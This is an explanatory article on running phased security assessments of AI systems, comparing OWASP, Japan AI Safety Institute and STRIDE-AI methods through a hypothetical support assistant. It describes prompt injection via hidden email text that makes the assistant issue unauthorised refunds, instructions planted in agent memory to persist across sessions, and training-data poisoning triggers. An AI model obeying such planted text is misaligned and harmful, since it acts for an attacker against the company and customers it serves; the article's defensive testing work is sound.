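# Assessing the security of an AI system in phases, from scoping to remediation

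## What a phased assessment of an AI system is

A security assessment is an organised attempt to find out how well a system resists deliberate misuse. A phased assessment divides this work into phases, starting with an agreement on what to examine and ending with a check that the repairs worked. Each phase has its own inputs and responsible people, and produces a deliverable, a document or data set that the next phase needs. The idea comes from ordinary software security. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an assessment as the process of determining how effectively its object meets specific security objectives. The object can be a computer, a network, a procedure or a person. Assessors can test it, examine its documents and settings, or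 interview the people who know it.

The assessment covers an AI system, meaning a model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, interfaces and infrastructure. The model, often a large language model that generates text, may be a small part of the engineering. Developers write standing instructions for it and often add a retrieval step, in which software fetches passages from a database or document store and gives them to the model with the user's request. Tools are functions that the model can trigger, such as a web search or a payment. NIST (2025) uses a similar scope in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which includes the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying it, and the software around it.

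### An instruction hidden in an email

In a hypothetical example, a company's customer-support assistant reads incoming email and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros. A tester sends it a complaint containing hidden text that tells it to refund the sender. The assistant sometimes just writes a polite reply and sometimes issues the refund.

This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker never logs in to anything and only writes something that the system will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. The trick can work because a language model receives instructions and data together, as one stretch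 of text, and predicts what comes next.

The tester now has a few log entries, and someone has to decide whether the problem is real. The test customer may have been entitled to the refund, or an automatic checker may have misread the log. If the problem is real, someone has to decide how serious it is. One wrongful refund of 200 euros is a nuisance, but a message that anyone can copy and send repeatedly is much worse. Someone then has to choose a response, which could range from rewording the prompt to removing the refund tool. Different people make these decisions, using different evidence. A log entry marked "refund issued" is not enough to answer any of these questions. It becomes a finding only when someone has confirmed the weakness, attached the evidence and stated the cause.

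### Scanning, penetration testing and red teaming

People who commission AI security assessments often use three terms interchangeably, then find they have bought the wrong service.

A vulnerability scan compares a system with a list of known weaknesses. It is quick and can check for many weaknesses, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners depend on stored signatures, report many weaknesses that do not exist, and cannot detect those that appear only when several small flaws combine. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, adapt vulnerability assessment, which is broader than a scan, to AI. Their version starts with an inventory of datasets, models and software libraries, then checks these for known problems such as unsigned model files or an exposed debugging interface. Such a check may reveal that the support assistant runs on an outdated library, but it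 will not show whether anyone could exploit that library to get money out of the assistant.

Penetration testing goes further, because the testers carry out the attack as a real attacker would. They usually work within a narrow agreed scope and, for AI systems, usually on a copy rather than the live service. A successful attack proves that a route exists and shows what an attacker could gain by it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since testers work to a deadline and real attackers can take as long as they need. Harguess and Ward add that attacks on AI systems often succeed only to a degree. If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10%, somebody who knows what the classifier is for has to judge whether that matters.

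In older security usage, a red team engagement simulates a whole adversary. The team gets an objective, such as stealing model data, and may use any technique a real attacker might, within legal and ethical limits. Defenders often do not know it is happening, so the exercise also tests whether they notice. It does not produce an inventory of weaknesses. Scarfone and colleagues observe that covert testers normally get in through the most basic holes and leave many others unexamined.

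The meaning of "red teaming" has shifted with its use in AI. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says that "AI red teaming" now covers such a broad range of practices that people disagree about what it can show. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), define it as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems, which would exclude a company's own team. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) infers from existing practice that the main aim is coverage, a comprehensive view of everything harmful that a system might do. This is nearly the opposite of the older meaning, in which a team picks one objective and takes the easiest route to it. A buyer who reads "we red-teamed the assistant" should find out which of these practices the phrase refers to.

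The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that red teams have an advantage over fixed benchmarks because they can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. It also warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can access.

The wider security assessment can use all of these methods, and it also includes reading documents and settings, which is easy to undervalue. According to Scarfone and colleagues, testing is less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. In the invented case, the assessor could learn from the refund tool's permissions whether anything outside the model checks a refund before the money is sent, while test emails could only hint at this.

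*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that red teaming and penetration testing should merge for AI. Under its rule, a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding when it establishes a feasible way for an attacker to influence the system and connects the resulting behaviour to a violated operational objective. The refund scenario qualifies once the attacker's route is shown to be feasible, but getting the support assistant to say something rude doesn't qualify unless courtesy is one of the objectives.

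### Where the phases come from

Scarfone and colleagues set out three phases as a minimum. In planning, assessors gather what they need to know about assets, threats and controls, and set the scope. In execution, they find vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, validate them. In post-execution, they identify root causes, recommend remedies and write a report. Radack (2008), in NIST's short summary, *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, calls carrying out the recommendations the most important part. Scarfone and colleagues divide penetration tests into four phases (planning, discovery, attack, reporting), with a loop from attack back to discovery because a successful break-in usually reveals more to examine. They note in a footnote that the actions can be grouped in many acceptable ways.

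*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) has seven sections: pre-engagement interactions, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. Practitioners began it in early 2009 after arguing about whether penetration tests had any value. According to PTES's *FAQ*, businesses were getting low-quality work and testers lacked guidance, so the group wanted a baseline that customers could demand. They included the report because they thought a standard for the test alone would be useless.

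These documents argue for phases on management grounds. Scarfone and colleagues say that a phased method is easy to follow and provides natural points for staff to change over, and that a repeatable method brings consistency and helps with scarce resources. These are sensible reasons, but they do not show that assessors who work in phases find more weaknesses than those who do not.

AI testing has adopted only part of this. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a comparison of the literature on generative AI red teaming and cybersecurity red teaming. The comparison found that generative AI red teaming was fragmented and short of standard methods, while cybersecurity red teaming had multi-stage processes and structured reporting. Several organisations have since published staged methods specifically for AI.

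### What AI changes

Spring and Bawa think the old structure carries over almost unchanged. They argue that because AI systems are software, AI red teaming belongs within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, which belongs within the same process for software generally, where there are more than four decades of practice to draw on. They also dispute three supposed differences between AI and other software. Software already posed safety risks in the 1980s, when a flaw in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Designers of car braking software already have to test whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. And software, they say, has always been probabilistic.

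That last claim is the weakest. It rests partly on Rice's theorem, which limits what can be proved in advance about a program's behavior, and on a 2021 flaw in the NGINX web server that let an attacker take control of the machine with a tiny change in input. But both points apply to deterministic programs, so they show that software is hard to predict, not that it can give different answers to the same question. Race conditions, where the outcome depends on the order in which operations finish, are a much better example (the Therac-25 flaw was one). However, engineers treat race conditions as defects to remove, whereas developers commonly build variation into AI systems on purpose, as Spring and Bawa acknowledge.

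This doesn't undermine their practical conclusion that organisations should keep one testing process instead of building a separate one for AI. They accept that the details need adapting, and some of those details matter quite a lot.

Scarfone and colleagues write that testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. That is good advice for a deterministic program, but a single repeat is weak evidence when a system's behaviour varies between runs, where a run is one execution of one test. If a system follows a hidden instruction in one run out of ten, an exact repeat of the test will come out clean nine times in ten even if nothing has been repaired. For the same reason, a tester who tries the attack only once before the fix will probably miss the vulnerability. Random behaviour calls for results in aggregate, but most security testing frameworks for language models treat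 each execution as an isolated event, according to an earlier study that *AVISE* (2026) cites.

The weakness is also harder to locate. The refund might go out because the model gives too much weight to text in an email, because someone has planted a false refund policy in the documents the assistant retrieves, or because the refund tool accepts any request the model sends. These causes can look identical from outside, but they need different repairs by different teams, and the model may belong to a supplier who will not change it for one customer.

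Some weaknesses have no known fix. Developers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field, by writing queries so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a language model has no built-in boundary between command and data for a developer to enforce. He recommends reducing the likelihood and the damage, above all with ordinary software that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. If the remaining risk is still intolerable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. NIST is similarly cautious about defences in general, because developers adopt many of them without a proof of security, on the grounds that they appear to work in practice, and new attacks may defeat them. The last phase of an assessment therefore often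 cannot close a weakness, and ends with a named person accepting the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the fixes.

### Why the order matters

A team that starts testing before agreeing on a scope tends to test whatever is easiest to reach, which with AI is usually the model through a chat window. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* treats the deployed system as the practical unit of assessment. A tester could spend weeks getting the assistant's model to produce forbidden remarks without ever sending the assistant an email, and the report would still look thorough. The scope also sets the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may touch, how and when they may do so, and when they must stop.

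Triage, which means checking, grouping and routing raw results, has to come before rating. Otherwise, people spend time rating results that are errors. Scarfone and colleagues note that checking one automated tool's results with a second often reproduces the same false positives, and that manual checking is more accurate but slow. In AI testing, the judge, which is the person or model that decides whether a run counts as a success, can also make mistakes.

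Skipping the rating wastes effort during remediation. Scarfone and colleagues describe a scanner that marks a file server as a moderate risk because it would send passwords unencrypted, although the server is public and uses no passwords. A team that makes repairs in the scanner's order will fix that server before something worse. It is just as easy to underrate a problem. The assistant's ability to read email from strangers is unremarkable on its own, as is its ability to issue small refunds, but the combination is a problem that a list of separate flaws will not show. Rating therefore assigns each finding a severity (how bad it is, by a stated scale of consequence and ease of exploitation), and the priority of the fix follows from severity, urgency and cost.

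The phases can overlap, and testers return to earlier ones when they discover parts of the system that nobody mapped. Scarfone and colleagues want assessors to report a critical weakness at once instead of saving it for the final report, and they expect most of the analysis to happen during testing. The order still matters because each deliverable depends on the one before it. For instance, an empty list of findings means very little to a reader who cannot also see what the testers were allowed to try and what they tried.

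| Phase | Question it answers | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What are we examining, for whom, and what may testers do? | Scope statement and rules of engagement |
| Map | What does the system consist of, and who could attack it, by what route and to what end? | System map, threat model and a list of testable risk scenarios |
| Test | What happens when someone tries these attacks, repeatedly? | Record of every run, with inputs, outputs and system version |
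| Triage | Which results are real, which belong together, and what caused them? | Confirmed findings, each with evidence and a stated cause |
| Rate | How bad is each finding? | Severity ratings with reasons |
| Fix | What do we repair, in what order, and who does it? | Remediation plan with priorities, and the changes made |
| Retest | Did the fixes work, and what risk remains? | Retest results and a signed acceptance of the residual risk |

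## How the published methodologies divide the work

None of the published methodologies has exactly the seven phases in the table above. Of the five described here, four divide the work into stages and the fifth divides it by the parts of the system. They begin similarly, with a scope or a threat model followed by attacks on the system. They differ most after the attacks, in who rates the severity of the results and whether the assessment ends with the delivery of the report.

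### OWASP's eight phases

Three of the five come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that produces security guidance through community-led projects. The newest, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, was published on 20 October 2026. Its phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications, interfaces that handle images or sound as well as text, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by choosing and using tools.

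NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described it phase by phase on 1 July, when it was still a draft open for public comment. The final version may differ in its details, and the company was also advertising its own contribution.

In the draft that NeuralTrust describes, planning covers the objectives, the skills the team needs and the rules of engagement. Testers then gather information about the target, for instance by inferring which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. Next they map every point where someone could reach or influence the system, and compare the map with published lists of known threats to produce a test plan. They carry out the hands-on attacks in the fourth phase.

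The persistence phase is probably the most useful one for AI agents. Testers check whether an attacker can corrupt the agent's memory or tools so that a compromise outlasts a single chat session, and whether the attacker can push the system into actions it should not take. Suppose the hypothetical support assistant kept notes on each customer. A hidden instruction saved in those notes might trigger a refund weeks later, in a conversation where nobody had sent anything suspicious. A tester who judged each email only by the immediate reply would miss this.

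In phase six, testers measure the damage and rate its severity. Phase seven covers both reporting and scoring, including the attack success rate (the share of runs in which the attack achieved its stated goal) and the false-positive rate. In the last phase, the team pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it and turns successful attacks into regression tests that run automatically when developers change the system.

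OWASP's methodology looks a lot like PTES, the older penetration testing standard, including its post-exploitation phase. PTES stops at the report, so OWASP's remediation phase is an improvement. The order of phases six and seven is odd, though, because a team that followed it literally would rate the severity of its results before working out how many were false positives. Most testers would presumably check an exploit before rating it, and OWASP may have dealt with this in the final text, but triage is not a phase of its own.

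OWASP (2025) published an earlier document than the manual, the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, in January 2025. Its blueprint has four parts, which cover the model, its implementation, the whole system and the system's behaviour at runtime. The page for OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* initiative lists both documents, so a contract that promises "the OWASP methodology" is ambiguous, and the buyer should ask for a title and a version number.

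### Japan's fifteen steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) devotes a much larger share of its steps to people and documents. The institute published version 1.10 on 31 March 2025, after trying the method on a system that combined a language model with document retrieval. According to the first edition, from September 2024, the guide is mainly for the managers who develop or provide an AI system and the executives above them. Its focus on people and documents is largely explained by this choice of audience over testers.

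The fifteen steps fall into three processes. Steps 1 to 5 cover planning and preparation. The manager responsible for developing and providing the system (the "owner") or the security department writes a proposal, and executives approve it. The organisation forms a red team, hiring outside testers if it has too few of its own, and the team writes a plan. Before attacking anything, the team prepares the test environment, warns the people who will receive monitoring alerts, and agrees whom to contact if something breaks.

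Steps 6 to 10 cover the attacks. The team writes risk scenarios, each describing a harmful outcome and how it could come about. It turns these into attack scenarios, which specify the environment, the point of access and the techniques, and then carries them out. It keeps records throughout. Afterwards, it asks the people in charge of the system to delete the temporary accounts and restore any settings they had relaxed.

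The last process, steps 11 to 15, consists of analysing the results, writing two reports, planning improvements and following up. The institute has published worked examples of the scenario list and both reports, but only in Japanese.

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants testers to be independent of the system's owner, but the owner still takes part in the whole process and supplies information about the system. It also wants the red team to include subject-matter experts, such as doctors or health lawyers for a healthcare system.

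The process is weakest at the end, because the organisation dissolves the red team once executives approve the improvement plan, before the improvements are made. At step 15, someone checks the settings, reviews documents or repeats the red teaming "if necessary". This fits poorly with the institute's own advice to keep records for reproducing each attack after the countermeasures are in place. By then, the people who know how to use the records may have moved on to other work. Reviewing the settings is also a poor substitute for attacking the system again when its behaviour varies between runs.

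### One report on facts, another on business impact

The guide's best idea is to split the reporting between the testers and the system's owner. At step 12, the testers report what they tried, by what route and under which conditions, with examples of successful attacks and why they counted them as successes. They also describe the risk at the system level, note whether the operators detected the attacks, and suggest remedies. The owner and other stakeholders then check this report for factual errors. At step 13, the owner writes a final report, using the testers' results to assess the business impact, the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it could do.

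In the refund example, the testers would report that text hidden in a customer's email led the assistant to issue a refund, and include the logs and the number of runs. They could also explain why they think the model followed the instruction. They are unlikely to know how many refunds the company can reverse, or how quickly the accounts department would spot a hundred small refunds, but the owner can find out. If testers have to guess, they may label a technique as serious because it impressed them.

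The division also makes disagreements easier to follow. If the testers think the refund problem is urgent and the owner thinks it is minor, a reader can see whether they disagree about what happened or about what it would cost. This can be hard to see in a single report that several people have edited.

The owner, who has a release date and a budget, decides how serious the testers' findings are and reviews their report before others rely on it. An owner who wants a smooth launch could ask for "corrections" that soften the findings, or accept the facts but rate their impact as low. The guide includes some safeguards. Testers must be independent, domain experts and the risk management department contribute to the final report, and executives must approve the improvement plan. However, the owner presents the final report to executives only when necessary. It would be safer, and take little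 extra work, to send executives both the testers' report and the final report, and to let the testers record where they disagree with the owner.

### STRIDE-AI and its locked steps

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) proposes a method for auditing AI systems in companies. It adapts STRIDE, an established list of six kinds of threat to software, and builds a six-phase assessment around it: scope definition, asset discovery, threat modelling, vulnerability assessment, penetration testing, and reporting with prioritised remediation steps. A web tool leads the auditor through the phases, records the scope, offers a checklist suited to the type of model, calculates risk scores and produces the report.

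The tool locks each later step until the auditor has met the prerequisites. This is the strictest ordering of the five methods, and it stops an auditor from writing the scope after the attacks. But the locks don't check the quality of the earlier work, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give no criteria for when a prerequisite counts as met. An auditor could forget the refund tool when listing the support assistant's assets and still move on to penetration testing.

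The larger problem is that the lifecycle ends with the report. It includes a list of remediation steps but no phase for carrying them out or testing the result. In the paper's case study, the researchers tested a chatbot, changed it, and ran the attacks again. The paper calls the last two stages phases four and five of the case study, which is confusing because phases four and five of the lifecycle are vulnerability assessment and penetration testing. The researchers seem to regard fixing and retesting as part of the job, but they left both out of the method that others are supposed to follow. The paper's comparison of existing frameworks gives a key limitation for every framework except its own, where this omission could have been listed.

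### OWASP's shorter list and its guide by layer

OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of an online resource called the AI Exchange, has eight general steps:

1. Define the objectives and scope.
2. Understand the AI system.
3. Identify potential threats.
4. Develop attack scenarios.
5. Run the tests.
6. Assess the risks.
7. Set priorities and mitigate the risks.
8. Retest the system to validate the fixes.

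This eight-step list is the closest match to the phases in the previous section, and the only one of the five that gives retesting its own numbered step without qualifying it as "if necessary". The list is only an outline, so it leaves out who should do what. Most of the detail is in separate instructions for particular threats, for agents, and for systems that retrieve documents. Agents and retrieval systems go through the same eight steps, but testers have more places to attack.

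The calculation of residual risk is in the wrong place. The team does it in step 7 but doesn't find out whether the fixes work until step 8, so the result can only be a forecast. If the company changes the assistant's prompt and assumes that this stops most hidden instructions, its estimate of the residual risk is a hypothesis that the retest may refute.

The OWASP (2025) *AI Testing Guide*, first published on 26 November 2025, has a different structure. The chapter list in OWASP's repository has a chapter on threat modelling, followed by testing of the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. ICT Frame's *OWASP Unveils AI Testing Guide (AITG)* (2025) reported that the project was aimed at developers, architects, data scientists, researchers and risk officers.

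These chapters correspond to layers of the system. They help a team see which parts it has tested, but they don't show what order to work in or what to do with the results. A team could therefore use the guide during the test phase of any of the other methods. For the support assistant, someone should also look at the server that stores the customer emails.

### Side by side

The entries for the OWASP manual rest on its published list of phases and on NeuralTrust's account of the draft.

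| Method | When someone rates risk or severity | Who rates it | Fixing and retesting | What must come before later steps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* | Phase 6, after the attacks | No named role | Remediation is phase 8, and successful attacks become regression tests | Scope and rules of engagement, without a formal lock | Triage as a phase, and a sign-off on residual risk |
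| Japan AI Safety Institute | Step 6, before the attacks, and step 13, after them | The red team's leader at step 6, the owner at step 13 | Step 14 covers fixes, and step 15 includes a retest if necessary | Executive approval of the proposal and later of the improvement plan | A compulsory retest, and a red team that still exists to do it |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, STRIDE-AI | In threat modelling, and after the attacks in the case study | The auditor | Outside the six phases, although the case study includes both | Each phase, enforced by the web tool | Separate roles for testers and owner, and attacks through images or sound |
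| OWASP, AI Exchange | Step 6, after the attacks | No named role | Steps 7 and 8 | For agents, a check that controls work under normal conditions | Roles and approvals |
| OWASP, *AI Testing Guide* | No main chapter | No named role | No main chapter | Threat modelling | A procedure for handling the results |

The timing column does not show that people are rating different things at different stages. At step 6 of the Japanese guide, the team hasn't attacked anything yet, so it estimates how feasible each attack is and how much harm it could do, then uses the estimate to decide what to test. At step 13, the owner has evidence. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that the owner can reuse the scale from step 6 to make comparison easier, but the owner should not simply copy the old rating. If the team thought the refund attack would need expert knowledge but then succeeded with a line of plain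 English, the rating has to change.

Early ratings also determine which risks go untested. In the institute's worked example, the team wrote seven risk scenarios and dropped one, about people reading documents they had no permission to see, after rating the attack's feasibility as low. That rating may well have been right, but testing can't correct the estimate for a dropped scenario, so readers of the final report need to know which scenarios the team dropped and why. For agents, OWASP's AI Exchange sensibly advises testers to decide the minimum coverage in advance and list the categories of threat they did not test.

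The column on gates also mixes different kinds of conditions. Executive approval shows that someone with authority has agreed to the work and its cost. The lock in the STRIDE-AI tool shows that the steps were done in order. The AI Exchange's check on normal behaviour is a sensible technical condition. If the refund tool's limit has never worked, an attacker who exceeds it has not defeated a control, and the team needs to know this before interpreting attacks.

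### Phases that loop

There is a good case against following the phases in a strict order, because testers often learn how a system works by attacking it. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes the prepared attacks as only a starting point and expects testers to change or add scenarios when they discover something new. A plan that forbade such changes would waste much of a skilled tester's ability.

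The system also changes after the assessment. The institute recommends further red teaming when the system's input data has drifted, or when developers have retrained the model or changed its security measures or system prompt. Developers may edit a system prompt at any time, and if every edit required a new proposal and executive approval, organisations would probably stop the assessments rather than the edits. The institute partly acknowledges this problem. It intends the full fifteen steps for a comprehensive exercise before release, and lets organisations select and adapt them for narrower tests later.

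Some weaknesses also enter long before the system is finished. In data poisoning, an attacker plants manipulated examples in the training data, for example so that a particular trigger will later produce a particular response. The institute warns that poisoned data is very hard to identify after training without direct access to it, and that red teaming has similar difficulty. An assessment in the week before release could carry out every phase perfectly and still miss the trigger. This is one reason some people would prefer to examine a system throughout its life, starting with its design. The institute advises analysing risks from an attacker's perspective while the system is still being planned.

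These are strong arguments against going through the phases only once and in one direction, but much weaker ones against having phases at all. A gate is a condition for starting a piece of work, and the team can meet it as often as needed. Suppose someone notices halfway through testing that the support assistant also reads attachments. The team goes back to the map, adds attachments, writes a new risk scenario and checks whether the rules of engagement allow sending infected files. This may take an hour, but the tester should still wait for that check before sending the file.

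Continuous testing shortens the cycle but requires the same decisions. If the company attacks the assistant automatically every night, it can use a standing scope and a map that it updates when the system changes. When a test fails, someone still has to check whether the failure is real before deciding how serious it is. The STRIDE-AI paper describes how later steps unlock, but not how an earlier one reopens when testing reveals an asset that nobody had listed, so the tool may be too rigid here.

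Repeating the phases does not solve the poisoning problem by itself. The team also has to include training data, or the supplier's evidence about it, in the scope. If the model's supplier will not share that evidence, the team should list the training data as untested.

### What ISO standards can add

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that their tool's reports align with ISO/IEC 27090, whose title describes it as guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems. Their reference list dates the standard 2024 and cites it as a final draft still under development. Its status may have changed since then, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check ISO's catalogue and ask which version a supplier means by "aligned".

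Judging by its title, ISO/IEC 27090 is also about how to address threats, and may contain little on how to run an assessment in phases. Other ISO standards cited in these methods have different purposes. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz take the general form of their risk score from ISO/IEC 27005, which deals with managing information security risks. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, and ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology. An organisation could have an excellent AI management system and still not know whether an email can make its assistant pay out money. Judging by their titles, none of these standards provides a procedure for AI red teaming, so citing one cannot replace a description of what the testers did.

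### Choosing a method

For a small team with one chatbot that only answers questions, the AI Exchange's eight steps are probably enough. They are short, they include the retest, and their instructions for prompt injection are detailed enough to follow. The Japanese guide's fifteen steps, with two rounds of executive approval, would take time that the team could spend on testing. The team should still decide in advance, as that guide does, who must hear immediately about a critical vulnerability. The STRIDE-AI tool could also serve as a checklist if the team adds fixing and retesting at the end.

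An agent with tools needs more testing. The invented support assistant is one, although customers may think of it as a chatbot, because it reads messages from strangers and can send money. The OWASP manual is a good starting point, mainly because of its persistence phase. The OWASP AI Exchange adds an important instruction to send crafted requests directly to the controls around a tool, bypassing the model. This test will show whether the refund limit exists only in the system prompt. For full red team exercises on agents, the AI Exchange recommends a separate guide, written jointly with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), as the primary method.

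The Japanese guide suits an outside auditor best. Auditors can vouch for what they did and saw, but they usually know much less about the client's business, so the two reports put the boundary in the right place. STRIDE-AI is also meant for auditing, and its locked steps could help an auditor show that the scope was set before the tests began. Neither method ensures that the auditor will still be engaged when the fixes are ready. The client should buy the retest with the original assessment, or agree at the start who will carry it out and give that person the full record of the attacks.

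## Setting the scope and the rules

Many decisions, such as ordering the retest, are easier to make before testing than after it. Teams record these decisions during scoping in the scope statement and the rules of engagement, which small teams often combine in one document.

A fictional retailer has built the support assistant to read every email sent to its support address. The assistant looks up the sender's customer record, retrieves passages from the refund policy and writes a reply. It can also call a tool that issues refunds of up to 200 euros. An outside provider runs the model on its own servers, while the retailer wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions) and built the refund tool.

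### The decision behind the assessment

A good question for the assessment is whether the retailer should launch the assistant with its refund tool switched on. Somebody has to decide this by a certain date, and the retailer could launch without the tool instead. This is a better question than whether the assistant is secure, which no test result could settle. Testers who know about the decision will spend more time looking for ways to get money out and less on rude replies.

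In step 1 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, managers write a proposal that states the purpose of the exercise and why it is needed, along with the target system, schedule, cost and team. In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, security practitioner devansh also wants the client to write down what would count as passing, which some clients cannot say. If the retailer would switch on the refund tool whatever the testers found, it might as well spend the money on monitoring.

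Sometimes the reason for an assessment is legal. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to do and document adversarial testing. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to resist attempts to manipulate them, though the Act does not prescribe a phased assessment. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An assistant that answers complaints and issues small refunds is probably not high-risk, but a lawyer should confirm this before the scope lists compliance as a purpose.

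### Where the system ends

The Japan AI Safety Institute has testers start with system and network diagrams and trace where the model's output goes. A manipulated model can mislead a person who reads its output. If other software turns the output into a database query or a command, whoever manipulates the model may also be able to attack the rest of the system. The assistant's output can become a payment, so the scope has to extend at least to the point where the refund tool hands over to the payment system.

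Testers also need to know whether each component is a commercial service, open-source software or the company's own work, because this largely determines how closely they can examine it. The institute's list of information to collect includes the permissions of every plug-in, the filters on the model's input and output, rate limits, the sources of any training data, whether the system trains on what users type, and the results of earlier red teaming. An engineer can gather most of this in an afternoon, while a tester without it may spend days inferring it from the assistant's replies.

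A narrow scope allows deeper testing in the time available but is more likely to miss weaknesses that arise between components. For the assistant, the best compromise is probably to test everything an email passes through on its way to a refund and leave out the retailer's other systems. In the first edition of its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute advised extending the scope, where needed, to the boundary with an external model service. Here that means checking how the retailer's server sends customer emails to the provider, where it keeps the access key, and what it does when the provider returns an error.

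The scope should also list what is out of bounds and give a reason for each exclusion, since an attacker can still target anything on the list. For example, a later reader who sees "We excluded the payment company because we have no right to test it" will know that a gap remains and why.

### How much the testers may see

In black-box testing, testers start with no inside knowledge of the system. In white-box testing, they get details of its design and internals, and in grey-box testing, they get partial knowledge. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, many exercises combine these approaches, component by component.

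Black-box testing comes closest to the position of an outside attacker, but the retailer's testers have only 15 working days, and an attacker has no such deadline. White-box testing lets them tailor attacks to the actual defences, which better tests whether those defences work, but it requires access that the client may be unable to give. The institute says that black-box testing is basically the only option for a commercial model that customers reach over the internet, and that the provider may supply few logs.

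The retailer therefore chooses grey-box access. The testers can read the system prompt and the tool definitions (descriptions given to the model of what each tool does), but not the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The drawback is that an attack devised using the prompt may look easier than it would be for someone who hasn't seen it. Testers should record what inside knowledge each attack used, so that whoever rates the attack can account for it. Raters shouldn't discount such attacks heavily, though, because system prompts often leak.

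At least one leading AI developer gives outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The aim is to bring the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems closer to the company's own. A retailer doesn't need this level of access for a support assistant, but it makes sense when the question is whether to trust the developer's own account of its risks.

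Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which shows how to report a lower level of access. It states at the top that the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, under terms that predated the new arrangement, and that the review is relatively lightweight. It adds that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, that it redacted nothing, and that the conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. Every assessment report should open with disclosures like these. Even an unused veto matters, because the public never sees blocked reviews and so cannot tell whether the published ones are typical. A client who wants such a right should have it written into the scope, where readers can learn of it.

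### A copy or the live system

Testing the live system gives the most realistic results because it includes the real monitoring, fraud checks and staff who respond to alerts, but it also puts real customers and money at risk. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that live testing can slow the service and interfere with its protective measures. If the system learns from its users, hostile inputs may also degrade it in ways that are hard to undo. Testing in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, avoids most of these risks, but the results may differ from those on the live system.

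The staging copy is the better choice for testing the assistant, provided someone first lists how it differs from the live system. Developers often switch off checks that get in their way. If the staging copy lacks the live system's fraud check, a refund attack might succeed in the test but fail in service. A worse error is to miss an attack that would succeed in service, which could happen if the staging copy uses an older version of the tool with fewer permissions.

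The same trade-off applies to the data. Real customer records are realistic, but every successful attack would expose real people's information to the testers, and probably to the model's provider. Synthetic records avoid this, but they have to be as untidy as the originals. If every synthetic customer has one order and no previous refund, testers will not discover that the assistant can refund the same order twice.

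One of devansh's proposed rules of engagement is to destroy all test data after the engagement. Taken literally, this rule would destroy the record of the attacks, which is needed for the retest. The retailer should name someone to keep that record securely and set a date for deleting it.

### Time, people and contracts

The Japan AI Safety Institute advises leaving enough time after testing to change the system. If testers deliver their report the afternoon before launch, the only realistic choices are to accept every problem they found or cancel the launch. The Institute also recommends having someone available who understands the connections to any neighbouring system that the attacks might affect. For the retailer, this is the person who looks after the link to the payment company.

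The institute recommends that a contract with outside testers set rules for handling confidential information, specify the security measures the testers need, ban subcontracting, and provide for audits where necessary. The ban on subcontracting ensures that the testers come from the firm the client vetted. The institute also suggests settling in advance who is liable if the exercise causes damage. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, so that they are independent.

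### What counts as a successful attack

Testers and clients can agree on the facts of an attack and still disagree about whether it worked. The Japan AI Safety Institute has the team decide beforehand how thoroughly to confirm that an attack works. Testers can show that the attack is possible, provide evidence of how likely it is to succeed, or carry it through to the end. Showing that it is possible is safe and takes little effort, and may only require noting that a component's version has a known flaw. Carrying it through is the most convincing option but also the most likely to break something.

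On a staging copy, testers have little reason to stop before the last level. The retailer defines success as getting the dummy payment system to issue a refund that the test customer is not entitled to. A reply that only promises a refund does not count, but testers should still record it because a customer might try to hold the company to the promise. Success should be defined before the first attack, because once there are results, everyone knows which wording would suit them.

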